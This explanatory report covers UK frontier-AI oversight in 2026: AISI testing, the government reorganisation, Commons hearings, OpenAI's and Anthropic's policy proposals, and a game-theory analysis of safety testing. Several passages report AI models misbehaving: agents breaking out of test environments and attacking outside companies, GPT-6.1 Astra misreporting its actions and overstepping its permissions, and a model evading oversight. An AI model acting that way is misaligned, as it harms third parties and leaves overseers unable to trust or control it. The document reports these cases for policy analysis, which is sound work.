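# UK AI safety regulation and developers' requests for clearer government expectations

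## How the UK oversees advanced AI without a dedicated law

The United Kingdom has no law specifically for the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) models. Existing regulators, such as the data protection and communications watchdogs, apply general law to the ways people and businesses use AI. A government research body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), examines the models themselves, with their developers' consent. The Labour Party promised binding regulation of those developers in its 2024 election manifesto, but neither of the two Labour prime ministers since then had introduced a bill by early December 2026.

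Over the same period, the companies have repeatedly asked the government to be more exact about what it expects developers to do, whether or not the law requires it. They first asked how the government's tests work, and later which precautions it wants. In 2026, some asked for binding rules.

### Basic terms

Frontier developers are companies that build AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Representatives of four of them (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind) gave evidence to MPs in October 2026, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

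A safety practice is a step a developer takes to reduce risk, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities, securing the files that contain it or reporting incidents. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic reported that versions of its Claude models had broken into three companies' computer systems during cybersecurity tests, according to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*.

Frontier developers usually set out their promises about such practices in a safety framework, a published policy on which risks the company tests for and what it will do at each level of risk. In a framework, a risk threshold is the level of capability or danger at which the developer must add protections, delay or stop. In the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI set one threshold at the point where a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological or chemical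 weapon. It promised not to release such a model without adequate safeguards, which are measures such as refusals, filters and monitoring that stop a model from giving harmful help or acting harmfully. Evidence to MPs in autumn 2026 showed that developers apply different thresholds and that each judges whether its own systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

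In pre-deployment testing, an outside body tests a developer's model before its release. In late 2024, for example, AISI and its American counterpart tested OpenAI's o1 model this way.

Governments can word an expectation loosely or tightly, and three kinds of wording recur in the UK debate.

A principle, such as "appropriate transparency and explainability", states a broad aim and leaves the method to the developer. That principle is one of five that the government published in 2023. A rule specifies the act, number or deadline that counts as compliance. For example, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require organisations within its scope to report serious attacks within 24 hours, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. A technical standard is a detailed specification that a standards body has agreed. One such standard, ISO/IEC 42001, covers how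 an organisation manages its AI systems.

Whether an expectation is legally binding does not depend on how exact it is. Parliament can enact a vague principle, and a company can make a voluntary commitment, meaning a public promise that no law enforces, in very exact terms. Most of what frontier developers have promised the UK government so far is voluntary.

### Two tracks

The first track of UK policy relies on existing regulators. In a written answer of April 2026, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), AI minister Kanishka Narayan wrote that AI is a general-purpose technology, so the government believes the vast majority of systems should be regulated at the point of use. The same model might draft marketing copy in one office and sort benefit claims in another. On this view, the regulator that knows the setting can judge the danger better than a single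 AI authority could. Ministers also argue that the approach leaves more room for innovation.

The Information Commissioner's Office oversees AI that processes personal data. The Competition and Markets Authority deals with AI's effects on markets and consumers, and Ofcom, the communications regulator, deals with AI on services covered by the Online Safety Act. For example, an employer that uses an AI product to screen job applicants is accountable to the Information Commissioner for how it handles their data, but the case may never involve the company that trained the underlying model.

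That last point is central to *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), a report by the Joint Committee on Human Rights, which is made up of MPs and peers. The committee described the law as patchy, with many regulators each tackling some harms and no single body co-ordinating them. It also objected that powerful developers can pass liability on to the organisations that deploy their systems, which often have fewer resources and less insight into the risks. In the accompanying summary, *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, the committee added that the laws that could apply to AI do so mainly at deployment, and that regulators have no power to test a system before release or to block one that poses unacceptable risks.

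The government's argument that general-purpose technology should be regulated where it is used is reasonable for a recruitment tool or a medical device, but weaker when the danger arises before any use. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke out of a testing environment and attacked real companies. OpenAI was still testing the agents, so there was no point of use at which a sector regulator could have stepped in beforehand. A September 2026 overview on Mondaq, a site that republishes lawyers' articles, discusses the episode alongside similar reports from Anthropic and Meta.

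The second track is the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI says it was founded in November 2023 and that its purpose is to give governments a scientific understanding of the risks of advanced AI. It calls itself the world's largest government team devoted to AI safety and security research. Its American counterpart receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point*, an Associated Press report published by WSOC-TV. In October 2025, Baroness Lloyd of Effra told the House of Lords on the government's behalf that the institute works on cyber and chemical-biological risks, criminal misuse and risks from autonomous systems (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

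Developers give AISI early access to their models by agreement. AISI's researchers test each model's capabilities and safeguards, then suggest changes. By late April 2026 they had tested more than 30 models from companies including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and Narayan told Parliament that their findings had led to tangible changes before release. Narayan has also said that, apart from the United States, no country but Britain has access to nearly all of the major Western companies' frontier models, IBTimes UK reported in August.

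Companies can still withhold this kind of broad access. In 2024, the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee complained that some developers had not let AISI test their models before release, despite their agreement the previous November, according to Rowe's *MPs on AI*. In 2026, Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 for pre-release testing, according to Mondaq. These refusals broke no law, because AISI has no statutory power to demand a model.

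The AI Security Institute (AISI) has not asked for such a power over developers' conduct either. Its staff wrote in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that they wanted to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal technical standards, and that they were not seeking to mandate requirements.

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) explains that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that AISI will see a new model before release or hear about an incident, and does not resolve disagreements between the institute and a company about whether a model is safe. The committee also listed the lack of any official definition of acceptable harm, or of risk thresholds, among the gaps in the UK's framework. A frontier developer can therefore cooperate fully with AISI and receive a detailed account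 of what its model can do, but still have no government statement of how much risk is acceptable.

### Who holds which role in December 2026

Older documents on this subject predate a government reorganisation. Andy Burnham replaced Keir Starmer as prime minister on 20 July 2026 and dissolved the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which had been responsible for AI policy since 2023, as The Straits Times' *Burnham picks Narayan as first British AI minister to attend Cabinet* reported. Two days later, the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) assigned AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and AISI to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and co-ordinates the rest of government.

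Narayan, previously a junior minister under Starmer, became the first AI minister to attend Cabinet. The post is based jointly in the Cabinet Office and the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade (DBIST), according to Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*. Jonathan Reynolds is DBIST's secretary of state.

Burnham also created an AI Taskforce to direct the government's AI strategy. Its chair, Patrick Vallance, is a former government chief scientific adviser and reports directly to the prime minister. The taskforce reports to Narayan and to the Cabinet Secretary, Antonia Romeo, the country's most senior civil servant. The taskforce and Louise Haigh, the First Secretary of State, are both part of a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) places AISI there too. The official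 who runs the taskforce day to day is Ollie Ilott, according to Civil Service World's *Director general appointed to lead AI Taskforce* (2026). The taskforce's stated remit is mostly growth and better public services, and it is not a safety regulator.

AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026), which briefed Burnham on the growing risks from AI at the end of November. The footer of the letter's web page still places AISI in the abolished DSIT. Ian Hogarth was AISI's chair when Raconteur covered the reorganisation in July. Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI, left both posts at the end of September to become vice-chair. The government had not yet chosen a new adviser when the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*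 (2026) announced the move.

It is less clear who would write an AI law. Verdict's *The fall of DSIT*, a trade-press account, puts AI regulation in DBIST, whereas the official fact sheet gives AI strategy to the Cabinet Office and does not mention AI regulation. Narayan holds a joint post across both departments, so a developer with a question about future rules would probably start with that office. A third department, the expanded Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, took over online safety and now sponsors the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill that DSIT had introduced, as an October 2026 article on Mondaq explains.

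The sector regulators kept their existing duties through all this.

Two committees did most of Parliament's work on AI oversight in 2026. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, chaired by the Labour MP Liam Byrne, scrutinises DBIST and opened a long-term inquiry into AI safety in October. The other was the Joint Committee on Human Rights, chaired by Alex Sobel, also a Labour MP. Such committees can summon witnesses and publish recommendations, to which the government normally replies, but they cannot make law or give orders to companies. The Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of other committees, questions the prime minister in person.

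### Timeline

- March 2023: the Conservative government publishes a white paper (a formal statement of proposed policy) with five general principles for existing regulators to apply to AI.
- November 2023: Britain hosts the first international AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, where developers agree to pre-deployment testing, and sets up the AI Safety Institute.
- May 2024: sixteen companies make voluntary commitments at a second summit, in Seoul, including a promise to publish safety frameworks.
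- July 2024: Labour wins office on a manifesto promise of "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models", which LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) quotes in a complaint that no bill had followed; the King's Speech, which lists a government's planned laws, repeats the aim in softer terms.
- February 2025: the technology secretary renames the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, to make plain that its scientists study serious dangers such as weapons and cyberattacks and do not police speech or bias, as Kyle explained in *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*.
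- July 2026: Burnham becomes prime minister, abolishes DSIT and moves AISI to the centre of government.
- 14 September 2026: the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for an AI bill and a new regulator.
- 18 November 2026: the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identifies ten gaps in the UK's framework for AI safety and recommends legislation.
- 30 November 2026: Burnham tells the Liaison Committee that humans must always retain control over AI, calls for an international agreement on four guardrails and announces a Cabinet committee on AI with himself in the chair.

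## What AI companies have asked the UK government to spell out

AI companies have asked the UK government to spell out how long its tests take, what happens if a test finds a fault, and which safety practices and risk thresholds count as adequate. Their requests also concern binding law.

A company can want one of these things without wanting the others. For example, a developer might welcome a fixed testing timetable but oppose any law on which models it may release.

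### Questions about testing, February 2024

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, companies including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to let the government's new AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Three months later, the Financial Times reported that developers wanted more detail about the agreement. They asked how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found faults, and they urged it to work faster, according to *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'* (Gale, 2024). They also asked which tests the institute was running and how it would share the results, according to MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models*.

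The newspaper relied on unnamed people close to the companies, so it is not clear which company made which request. OpenAI and Meta declined to comment. Google DeepMind spoke publicly only about working with the institute on robust evaluations and best practice.

The institute had already begun testing models, including Google's Gemini Ultra. It focused on misuse, especially cyberattacks, with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the intelligence agency GCHQ. Government contracts showed spending on tests for jailbreaking (wording a prompt so that a chatbot ignores its safeguards) and spear-phishing (deceptive emails aimed at a particular person). Developers could therefore guess what some tests covered, but not what result would count as a failure.

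A government spokesperson replied that the institute would "share findings with developers as appropriate". If it found risks, the spokesperson added, "we would expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching".

That answer made clear that repairs should come before release, but it gave no timetable and did not specify who would decide which findings to share or which action was relevant. Suppose testers had found, two weeks before a launch, that a chatbot would help write convincing phishing emails. The developer could have postponed the launch, added a filter or merely tightened its terms of use, and each response would have fitted the government's wording. The newspaper's sources also pointed out that no law obliged the companies to change or delay a product because of the tests.

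The government had some reason to be vague. The institute was three months old and its methods were new, so a promise to finish within a fixed number of days might have forced it to cut tests short.

### Microsoft and Meta on conflicting rules, February 2026

Two years later, companies raised the separate problem of too many governments taking different approaches. Ginny Badanes, Microsoft's general manager of tech for society, and Rob Sherman, Meta's deputy chief privacy officer for policy, gave evidence to the Joint Committee on Human Rights on 25 February 2026. Both welcomed closer alignment of regulatory standards worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK*.

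Badanes told the committee that the problem was fragmentation, not a lack of activity. Companies develop, test and deploy advanced AI across borders, and she worried that a patchwork of approaches would fail to address the risks they were all trying to reduce. Common international standards could provide a baseline of agreement. Sherman said that Meta does not build separate models for different countries. A model it offers in Britain, California and the European Union (EU) therefore has to satisfy all three, even if each requires a different test or report.

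The two companies were asking about substance, but not for more British detail. The government could satisfy them by adopting an international standard and writing very little itself. If it instead published its own exact list that differed from the European one, developers would know what the government wanted but would still face the fragmentation that Badanes described.

Both witnesses were broadly content with British policy. Badanes called it "a sensible start" and argued that strong but proportionate regulation would help win public trust. Sherman described the policy as "a global model" in some respects.

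### OpenAI's change of position, September 2026

OpenAI called for binding national safety rules in September, according to Euronews' *OpenAI makes U-turn and calls for binding national AI safety rules* (2026). A week earlier, it had released GPT-6 Astra, which it had delayed over cybersecurity concerns. OpenAI wanted independent assessments and rules for when AI development should slow or stop. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* reported that it also wanted the law to focus on the biggest AI companies and not treat every small firm experimenting with a language model the same way.

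OpenAI's position has changed less than "U-turn" suggests. In June, it had already proposed an American law requiring a government evaluation before release, according to Khan's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on that proposal for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. But OpenAI insisted at the time that the evaluator should not approve or block models. A rule on when development must stop goes further, because someone must be able to enforce it.

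OpenAI does not appear to have addressed its call to Britain in particular. TechRadar presented it as advice to governments in general and set it beside the Joint Committee on Human Rights' demand for an AI bill, while Euronews described it in a German headline as a demand for American rules. Still, its narrow scope resembles Labour's 2024 promise to regulate "the handful of companies" with the most powerful models, so a British minister who wanted such a bill could cite OpenAI in support.

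### The Commons hearing of 13 October 2026

On 22 September, MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee sent ten questions to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta. According to the news site Infobae, the questions covered compulsory safety tests, AISI's access to models and training data, and the personal responsibility of executives who approve a release. LBC reported in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to face MPs amid AI safety concerns* that the committee also planned to find out whether the companies would accept compulsory reporting of serious incidents, such as deceptive behaviour by an AI system.

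All four companies sent representatives on 13 October. According to Infobae, the committee's chair, Liam Byrne, told Wired that the session was an attempt to show how widely the companies disagreed and that nobody could trust voluntary self-regulation. Although Byrne was arguing for a position, the companies did disagree.

**Anthropic** gave the plainest answer. Liam Booth-Smith, its head of policy for Europe, the Middle East and Africa, said that rules should be mandatory and that voluntary commitments are not enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has since given the main argument for that view, which is that even one company abandoning its voluntary commitments is enough to put the public at risk, according to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026). Anthropic itself showed how easily a company can step outside a voluntary arrangement when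 it kept Claude Mythos 5.1 out of pre-release testing the same year.

**OpenAI** wanted some requirements to be mandatory, starting with incident reporting. Tom Duff Gordon, who holds the equivalent post there, told MPs that relying entirely on voluntary commitments was a poor long-term plan for the most advanced models. He also supported an international convention. There is a good case for starting with incidents, because Parliament could require companies to report them without first deciding how much risk is acceptable, and the reports would give ministers evidence for later rules. But incidents are hard to define. An AI agent that leaves its test environment and does no damage might count under one definition and not another.

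When MPs asked whether **Google DeepMind** supported a compulsory legal framework, Owen Larter, who works on public policy there, replied that the company's priority was work on standards. He did not rule out a law. A defender of setting standards before legislating could point out that until experts agree on what an adequate test is, regulators would struggle to enforce a legal duty to test models "adequately", and two careful developers could read it differently. But nothing obliges a developer to follow a standard in the meantime, and Larter's answer, as Infobae reported it, gave no deadline for the work.

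**Meta** preferred to build on the existing sector regulators. Sherman, again its witness, welcomed the fact that Britain was not starting from nothing. Those regulators have staff, legal powers and experience of the settings in which people use AI. According to Computer Weekly, several had told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that they lacked resources more than powers. Extra money might therefore achieve more, and sooner, than a new Act. Meta's approach works less well for dangers that arise before anyone uses a model.

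The hearing also returned to a question from 2024 about what happens when testers find a fault. Booth-Smith said that Anthropic would withdraw a model if AISI or one of the intelligence agencies presented convincing evidence that it was unsafe, according to TVN24's *Deklaracja OpenAI i Anthropic w sprawie niebezpiecznych modeli AI*. Duff Gordon said that OpenAI would investigate such a warning immediately and could halt training, deployment or release if it controlled the model. Both men warned that their companies do not always control their models, because other firms may run them on their own infrastructure.

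These promises are firmer than those the government obtained publicly in 2024. But each company would still judge the evidence for itself, and neither side has an official threshold to appeal to.

OpenAI had made a similar judgement alone a few weeks earlier, when it cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to LBC's *OpenAI ‘not racing to the bottom’ on AI safety, MPs told*, Duff Gordon told MPs that the model "didn't refuse enough" and "hadn't progressed enough with alignment" (the match between a model's behaviour and its developer's intentions). He cited the decision as proof that the company takes safety seriously. But OpenAI both set and applied the standard for "enough", and a less cautious company could have lawfully released the same model.

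### What OpenAI's blueprint would specify

OpenAI and Anthropic have written their most detailed public proposals for US policymakers. But these proposals are the best evidence of what the two companies mean by clear expectations, and British officials could borrow from them.

OpenAI's blueprint, published on 2 June 2026, would have developers evaluate their models for severe risks, including cyberattacks, loss of human control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They would also publish their safety frameworks, report critical safety incidents, secure unreleased model files and protect whistleblowers. Large developers would also hire an independent auditor every year.

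The central proposal is a compulsory evaluation of the most capable models by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), AISI's American counterpart. With it, OpenAI answered the two procedural questions developers had asked the UK government in 2024. Congress would set a deadline for the test, and if CAISI missed it, the developer could release the model without penalty. If CAISI found a fault, it would recommend changes, but the developer would decide whether to release the model and would have to publish the findings and its own response.

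Khan objected that if several developers finished models in the same month and CAISI had too few staff to evaluate them all by the deadline, developers could release them without a completed evaluation. Khan suggested a time-limited extension instead of automatic permission. The blueprint would keep developers liable for severe harms, but Khan pointed out that liability does not undo a catastrophe.

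OpenAI left the substance much more open. It never defined "severe risk", although the duties on evaluation, whistleblowing and liability all depend on the term. Khan found that experts have no agreed way to measure loss of control or recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of more capable AI. They lack agreed methods even for evaluating cyber and weapons capabilities. OpenAI proposed that CAISI develop the methods later, with the companies whose models it would measure.

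Incident reporting, which Duff Gordon would put first in Britain, has the same weakness. Khan compared it with a 2022 American law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure. Four years after Congress passed that law, officials still had not settled which incidents companies must report. OpenAI did not specify the threshold, deadline, named recipient or confidentiality rules that a workable reporting duty would need.

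Khan judged the transparency duties the most ready to start, because lawmakers could copy the format from existing safety frameworks, Californian law and the EU's code of practice. Whistleblower protection could also start sooner, because it has well-tested legal models. The annual audits would take longer, because few outside firms are qualified to do them. Khan argued that government staff might do the audits faster and more independently, since there are only about five frontier developers to examine.

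OpenAI described its recommendations for CAISI as guiding principles and proposed that the centre take on new duties gradually, as its staff and funding grew. That is sensible for a new institution, but it means that a company calling for firmer public rules offered principles on the hardest questions and left the government to set the thresholds. Khan also warned that whoever defines a benchmark for recursive self-improvement decides what counts as dangerous. If ministers ask developers to help define these terms, they need to keep control of the final wording.

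### What Anthropic's framework and draft bill would specify

Anthropic published its own Advanced AI Framework eight days after OpenAI's blueprint. Amodei's accompanying essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, contrasts the rapid advance of AI with the slowness of political institutions, which it compares to Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a full day to say hello. The company proposed a testing regime modelled on American aviation safety, in which the government could block or reverse the deployment of a model that fails. Khan noted that Anthropic differed sharply from OpenAI on this point.

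The company later turned the framework into a draft bill and shared it with members of Congress. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), a law firm's summary, contains several exact figures:

- Under the framework, the rules would cover only developers of very large models whose annual AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion.
- Outside evaluators, registered with the Department of Commerce, would review each developer regularly and report certain imminent risks within 72 hours.
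- The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model's escape from its developer's control.
- Only the Department of Commerce could seek such a block, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

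Most of these are rules in the sense used earlier, because anyone can check them against a number or a date. For example, a developer knows what it spends on research, and an evaluator knows whether 72 hours have passed. The blocking test is harder to check. Officials would need reliable capability tests to show a judge that a model was likely to cause harm on that scale, perhaps before it had caused any. So a precise threshold does not remove the measurement problem that Khan identified in OpenAI's blueprint.

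The threshold is also high. Baker Botts observed that none of the incidents the leading laboratories had recently disclosed had caused widespread deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The blocking power would not cover a model that threatened $900 million in damage and no serious injuries.

The draft drew strong criticism in the United States, partly because it would override some state laws. Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company would revise that part. He also said the draft did not include everything Anthropic wanted, partly because some of Amodei's newer ideas were not yet ready to be written as legislation. The commentator thezvi quoted the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, but argued that the bill fell short of the very strong federal standard that Anthropic had set as the condition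 for overriding state laws.

### Amodei's two essays on pace

Those newer ideas concern the speed of AI development as well as the safety of each finished model. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called on developers to improve their models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Amodei's reasons were that AI was increasingly helping to build its successors and that OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems during a test that summer. He feared that within six to twelve months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet.

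Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access, similar to an employee's, to check its training processes and promises as well as its finished models. Second, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Third, governments would seek agreements with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for others.

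He wrote that laws take time, so developers should work together on voluntary standards in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. That brings him closer to Google DeepMind's position than the October hearing suggested. Both companies want work on standards now, and Anthropic also wants a law.

According to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed Amodei's call, while Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace. Competing companies that agree to slow down may break competition law, so Amodei asked for a narrow exemption. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the American competition regulator, said he was "deeply suspicious" of such requests from companies that were also lobbying for new regulation.

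On 30 November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out "an early outline of possible frontier AI legislation" with five principles: risk assessment, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. InfoCom reported that developers would assess the risks of training and using models internally as well as of releasing them, and that state agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out compulsory tests.

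The speed limit is the most specific of the five. Amodei wants the law to make developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable new model to help improve future models. Without a delay, a company could use each new model to help build the next, several times over, before anyone had properly examined the first. Anthropic plans to try a voluntary wait of 14 days. It has also postponed training its next advanced model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment.

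The pacing principle is much less exact. It would let the authorities block training or deployment when a model's capabilities passed certain limits and its safeguards had not improved to match. Under Amodei's outline, somebody would still need to choose those limits and decide whether the safeguards had improved enough.

He also moved away from part of the draft bill. He now argued that federal law should set minimum requirements and leave states free to go further, and that companies that complied should remain liable for harm they cause. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi read the five principles as a minimum for effective legislation but considered Anthropic's idea of good practice "woefully inadequate".

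Amodei timed the essay for American politics. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that the Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, which may revive stalled AI legislation. *Anthropic, OpenAI Step Up Push For Stricter AI Safety Rules* (Grande, 2026) reports that OpenAI's leadership renewed its call for tighter controls on the same day. Neither company has published a comparably detailed text for a British bill.

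### The requests compared

| Company | Request | Would it bind developers? |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in AISI's testing scheme, February 2024 | Details of the tests, their length, the feedback and the consequences of a fault | No. The tests were voluntary |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | International standards that reduce conflicts between countries' rules | Only where a government wrote the standards into law |
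| Meta, February and October 2026 | More closely aligned international standards, and reliance on existing UK regulators | Existing law already binds companies, but Meta sought no new frontier duties |
| Google DeepMind, October 2026 | Work on standards first | Not without a law or contract that requires compliance |
| OpenAI, June 2026 (US proposal) | Compulsory evaluation before release, annual audits and incident reports | Yes, but the evaluator could not block a release |
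| OpenAI, September 2026 (national rules in general) | Independent assessments, and rules for when development should slow or stop | Yes, for the biggest companies |
| OpenAI, October 2026 (UK hearing) | Some mandatory elements, starting with incident reporting, and an international convention | Partly |
| Anthropic, October 2026 (UK hearing) | Mandatory rules | Yes |
| Anthropic, draft US bill of 2026 | Risk tests, published safety plans, outside review and incident reports | Yes. A court could block a model above the harm threshold |
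| Anthropic, November 2026 (Amodei's outline for US law) | Embedded evaluators, a wait of 60 to 90 days and limits tied to safeguards | Yes, if Congress enacted it. Anthropic's own 14-day trial is voluntary |

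## Why a developer would want the government to define good practice

A developer can run any test it thinks worthwhile, or slow down, without a law requiring it. Townhall's *What's Really Behind the Call to Regulate AI* (2026), an opinion column hostile to the companies, makes this point against them. A company that asks ministers to define good practice must therefore hope for something it cannot get alone.

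Developers and their staff have given several reasons for wanting the government to define good practice, but the evidence for them is uneven. The best documented reason is protection from less careful competitors.

### Competitors who skip a test

Testing a model takes time, and a competitor that skips the test can reach customers first. In July 2026, 1,171 employees of frontier AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support work on ways to slow automated AI research. They wrote that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed it. Leo Gao, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, added that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally", according to Shivam's *Why over 1000 AI researchers want governments ready to slow AI progress*.

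These people were describing pressure they feel and did not measure what any particular test costs. They were also writing more about the pace of research than about testing. But an outsider described the market similarly. In August, Ferguson, who chairs the American competition regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), called competition between developers "pretty ferocious" and pointed to almost weekly releases, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). At that rate, a company that spends a month on tests can expect its rivals to release several models during that month.

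A simple game with two companies shows how this pressure can override good intentions. Each company decides, without knowing what the other will do, whether to run a costly safety test. The numbers are illustrative and show how well each company does.

| | B tests | B skips |
|---|---|---|
| **A tests** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 1, B gets 4 |
| **A skips** | A gets 4, B gets 1 | A gets 2, B gets 2 |

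If B tests, A gets 3 by testing and 4 by skipping, because skipping lets it launch first. If B skips, A gets 1 by testing and 2 by skipping. Skipping is better for A in both cases, and the same is true for B. Both companies therefore skip and get 2 each, although both would have preferred the outcome in which both test and get 3.

Now suppose a regulator fines any company that skips testing, which reduces its payoff by 2. Skipping then yields 2 instead of 4 if the other company tests, and 0 instead of 2 if it does not. Testing still yields 3 in the first case and 1 in the second, so it becomes the better choice in both.

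That result assumes the regulator catches and fines every company that skips testing, which a vague duty makes unlikely. If the law required only "appropriate" testing, a company could run a few automated checks in an afternoon, call them appropriate and leave the regulator to prove otherwise. Let *p* be the probability that a company is fined for skipping the real test. Skipping gains the company 1 and costs it 2*p* on average, so testing is better only if *p* is greater than one half. With *p* at 0.4, a company facing a careful rival expects 4 − 0.8 = 3.2 from skipping and 3 from testing, so both companies skip the test despite the law.

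Parliament could make up for a low probability of punishment with a larger fine. At *p* = 0.4, any fine above 2.5 would be enough. But under a vague duty, the regulator may also fine companies that did test, if it later decides that they chose the wrong method. Let *q* be the probability of that mistake. With a fine of 2, testing is then cheaper than skipping only if *p* exceeds *q* by more than one half. If the regulator fines 60% of the companies that skip and 20% of those that test, the gap is 0.4 and skipping is cheaper again. A larger fine would restore the incentive to test, but careful companies that the regulator misjudged would also pay more.

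So a developer that wants to test has reason to ask for a duty that is exact as well as binding, and to insist that it cover competitors. If the regulator can fine only A, then A tests, B skips and A ends up with 1, which is less than the 2 it had with no law. A British duty would have this flaw if it bound companies based in London but not foreign companies selling similar models in Britain.

The game assumes that developers gain by skipping testing, which some people in the industry doubt. Zuckerberg argues that developers already have strong incentives to move at a safe pace, which would change the payoffs in the table. If a careless company would lose enough customers in a scandal, testing is the better choice even without a fine.

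Amodei also thinks competition can reward responsible practices. In the November essay, he describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down that a particular responsible practice drew them to Anthropic. He writes that once a few have done this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. But he still calls the commercial race to the bottom "very real".

### OpenAI's own threshold for GPT-6.1 Astra

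OpenAI gave up some of this competitive advantage on 28 September 2026, when it confirmed the cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra, which Duff Gordon later cited to MPs. It had planned to add the model to ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, in October. The announcement came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference and on the same day that Anthropic launched Sonnet 5.5, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen ‘GPT-6.1 Astra’ Over Safety Failures*.

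The new model was better than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, at finishing demanding tasks without help. But OpenAI's tests showed that it was less honest about which actions it had taken, and that it went ahead with work without first asking the user's permission. In some cases it tried to use outside tools and services even when that might have been unsafe, according to Reporter.gr's *Η OpenAI ακυρώνει την κυκλοφορία νέου μοντέλου τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek account of the Wall Street Journal's report.

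Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between models that stop at every obstacle and get little done, which OpenAI calls laziness, and models trained to persist, which may overstep their limits. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy, but Jain said it "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authority or telling users what it had done, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI scraps GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026).

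OpenAI set that bar itself, and the published accounts only compare the model with its predecessor, so outsiders cannot tell how much deception OpenAI would have accepted. It is also unclear whether GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI did release, would have passed a test set by someone else. OpenAI had warned that GPT-6 Astra can sometimes evade human oversight.

Jain also said that OpenAI wants its models to be safe inside the company but has "an extremely high bar" for shipping them to users. Internal use matters too, since the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, did so during a test. Anyone who wrote a public threshold would have to decide whether it applied only at release or earlier as well.

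The cancellation counts against the most pessimistic reading of the two-company game, because OpenAI accepted a loss while a rival launched. But the Hugging Face attack had already put OpenAI under heavy scrutiny, and a company under less scrutiny that month might not have cancelled.

### A benchmark for courts and customers

When something goes wrong, a company has to defend its decisions to people who did not make them. On 30 September, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies over risks to consumers. The FTC has broad authority over unfair or deceptive practices (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). That authority does not come with a list of tests for developers to run.

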